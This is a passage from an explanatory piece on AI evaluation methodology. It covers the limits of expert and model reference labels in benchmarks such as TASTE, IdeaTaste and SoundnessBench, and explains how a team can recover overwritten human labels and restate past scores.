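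Model labels have the same problem, since the same formula applies to them, and a labelling model that shares errors with one of the systems may fall below 50% sooner. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to opinions, because a chatbot's users remain the authority on whether they felt insulted, however capable the chatbot becomes.

Models' disagreements with experts on TASTE mostly don't look like insight. An expert has no reason to defer to a judgement that depends on which proposal came first, and reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose preferences changed most tended to score lowest.

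Evaluators can raise the human ceiling with better experts, more time and larger panels. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that its researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and the timetable did allot six minutes for reading and four for discussion. More time would probably have resolved some disagreements, since Baig and colleagues traced 37% of them to misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about the prompt or ignorance of earlier work. But it might not have resolved the 23% that came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

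Voting helps only if the panel's members are right more often than not. If nine experts are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the wrong answer is more persuasive and each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

Another reply is to divide a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this for long scientific instructions. Experts write grading guidance in advance, and a program uses it to score answers. An expert may be able to list what a good answer must contain without being able to write the whole answer quickly. However, a sound approach that the guidance's author didn't foresee earns no credit, and an answer can satisfy every point and still fail as a whole. Someone also has to decide how much each part counts. TASTE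 scored a proposal's aims and approach separately but didn't settle how to weigh them.

Evaluators can also wait for the outcome. A forecast that a technique will generalise is much easier to judge once someone has tried it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a weaker kind of outcome on a large scale. It gave AI agents a research field's literature up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with papers the field published in 2026. The agents came closer to people in choosing a direction than in turning it into a concrete approach.

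Published papers show which ideas researchers chose to pursue, which aren't necessarily the ones worth pursuing, so an agent with a brilliant idea that the field ignored would score poorly. *IdeaTaste* checked for this by having experts review proposals without knowing which were written by humans, and proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests that the agents had not found overlooked opportunities, but it again relies on experts' opinions. Published papers will also become a less independent reference as researchers increasingly use AI to plan their work.

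True outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and some are never observed, such as the results of projects that were not funded. In safety work, the outcome that would settle a question may be the accident that the evaluation was supposed to prevent. Some judgements will be too hard for experts, impossible to divide into checkable parts, and without a safe outcome to wait for. An evaluator has no sound reference label for these, so it is better to report the question as unresolved than to use a model's answer as the label.

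### Recovering labels that someone has overwritten

If a team discovers that model labels have replaced its human ones, it should first stop changing the file and save a copy. The original labels often survive elsewhere. Likely places include the repository's version history, dataset-hosting sites, web archives, the annotation company's records, and the computers of researchers who used the dataset before the change. The team should match items by their identifiers and text, because a later version may have reordered them.

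Old evaluation results can also help reconstruct a missing answer key. For a yes/no item, one system's saved answer and its mark are enough. If a filter classified an item as "harmful" and was marked wrong, the old label was "harmless". On multiple-choice items, an answer marked correct gives the old label, and one marked wrong rules out an option, so results from several systems may recover most of the key. This method recovers only the final labels, not the individual annotators' votes.

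If the original human labels are gone, people will have to label a random sample again, following the original guidelines and without seeing the model's labels. The new labels can replace the old ones for facts and written rules, but not for opinions. Asking people in 2026 whether a joke is offensive doesn't show what people thought in 2019, so the team should present new opinion labels as a new measurement.

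The team can then restate past scores if it has the systems' saved outputs. Suppose a filter's published score is 94% against model-generated labels, and its saved verdicts match people's new labels on 505 of 574 randomly chosen replies. Its restated score is 88%, with a margin of error of just under 3 points. To restate a comparison between two filters, the team should score both on the same replies. If a system's outputs are lost and nobody can run it again, the team should note that its old score is based on model labels.

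*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, shows a good way to publish the results. Its original labels came from reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and experts later relabelled a subset after reading only the proposals. The benchmark scores the same predictions from each model against the original labels, against the experts' labels, and on the items where the two agree, so any difference between the first two scores must come from the labels. The third score is useful for comparison but shouldn't replace the other two, because it leaves out the disputed items and still includes any errors that both sets of labels share.

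The restated results should also show accuracy for each label. Judged against the expert labels in *SoundnessBench*, Llama 3.3 70B correctly labelled every sound proposal but only 5% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly labelled 56% of the weak proposals and 74% of the sound ones. A single accuracy figure would depend heavily on the share of weak proposals in the sample.
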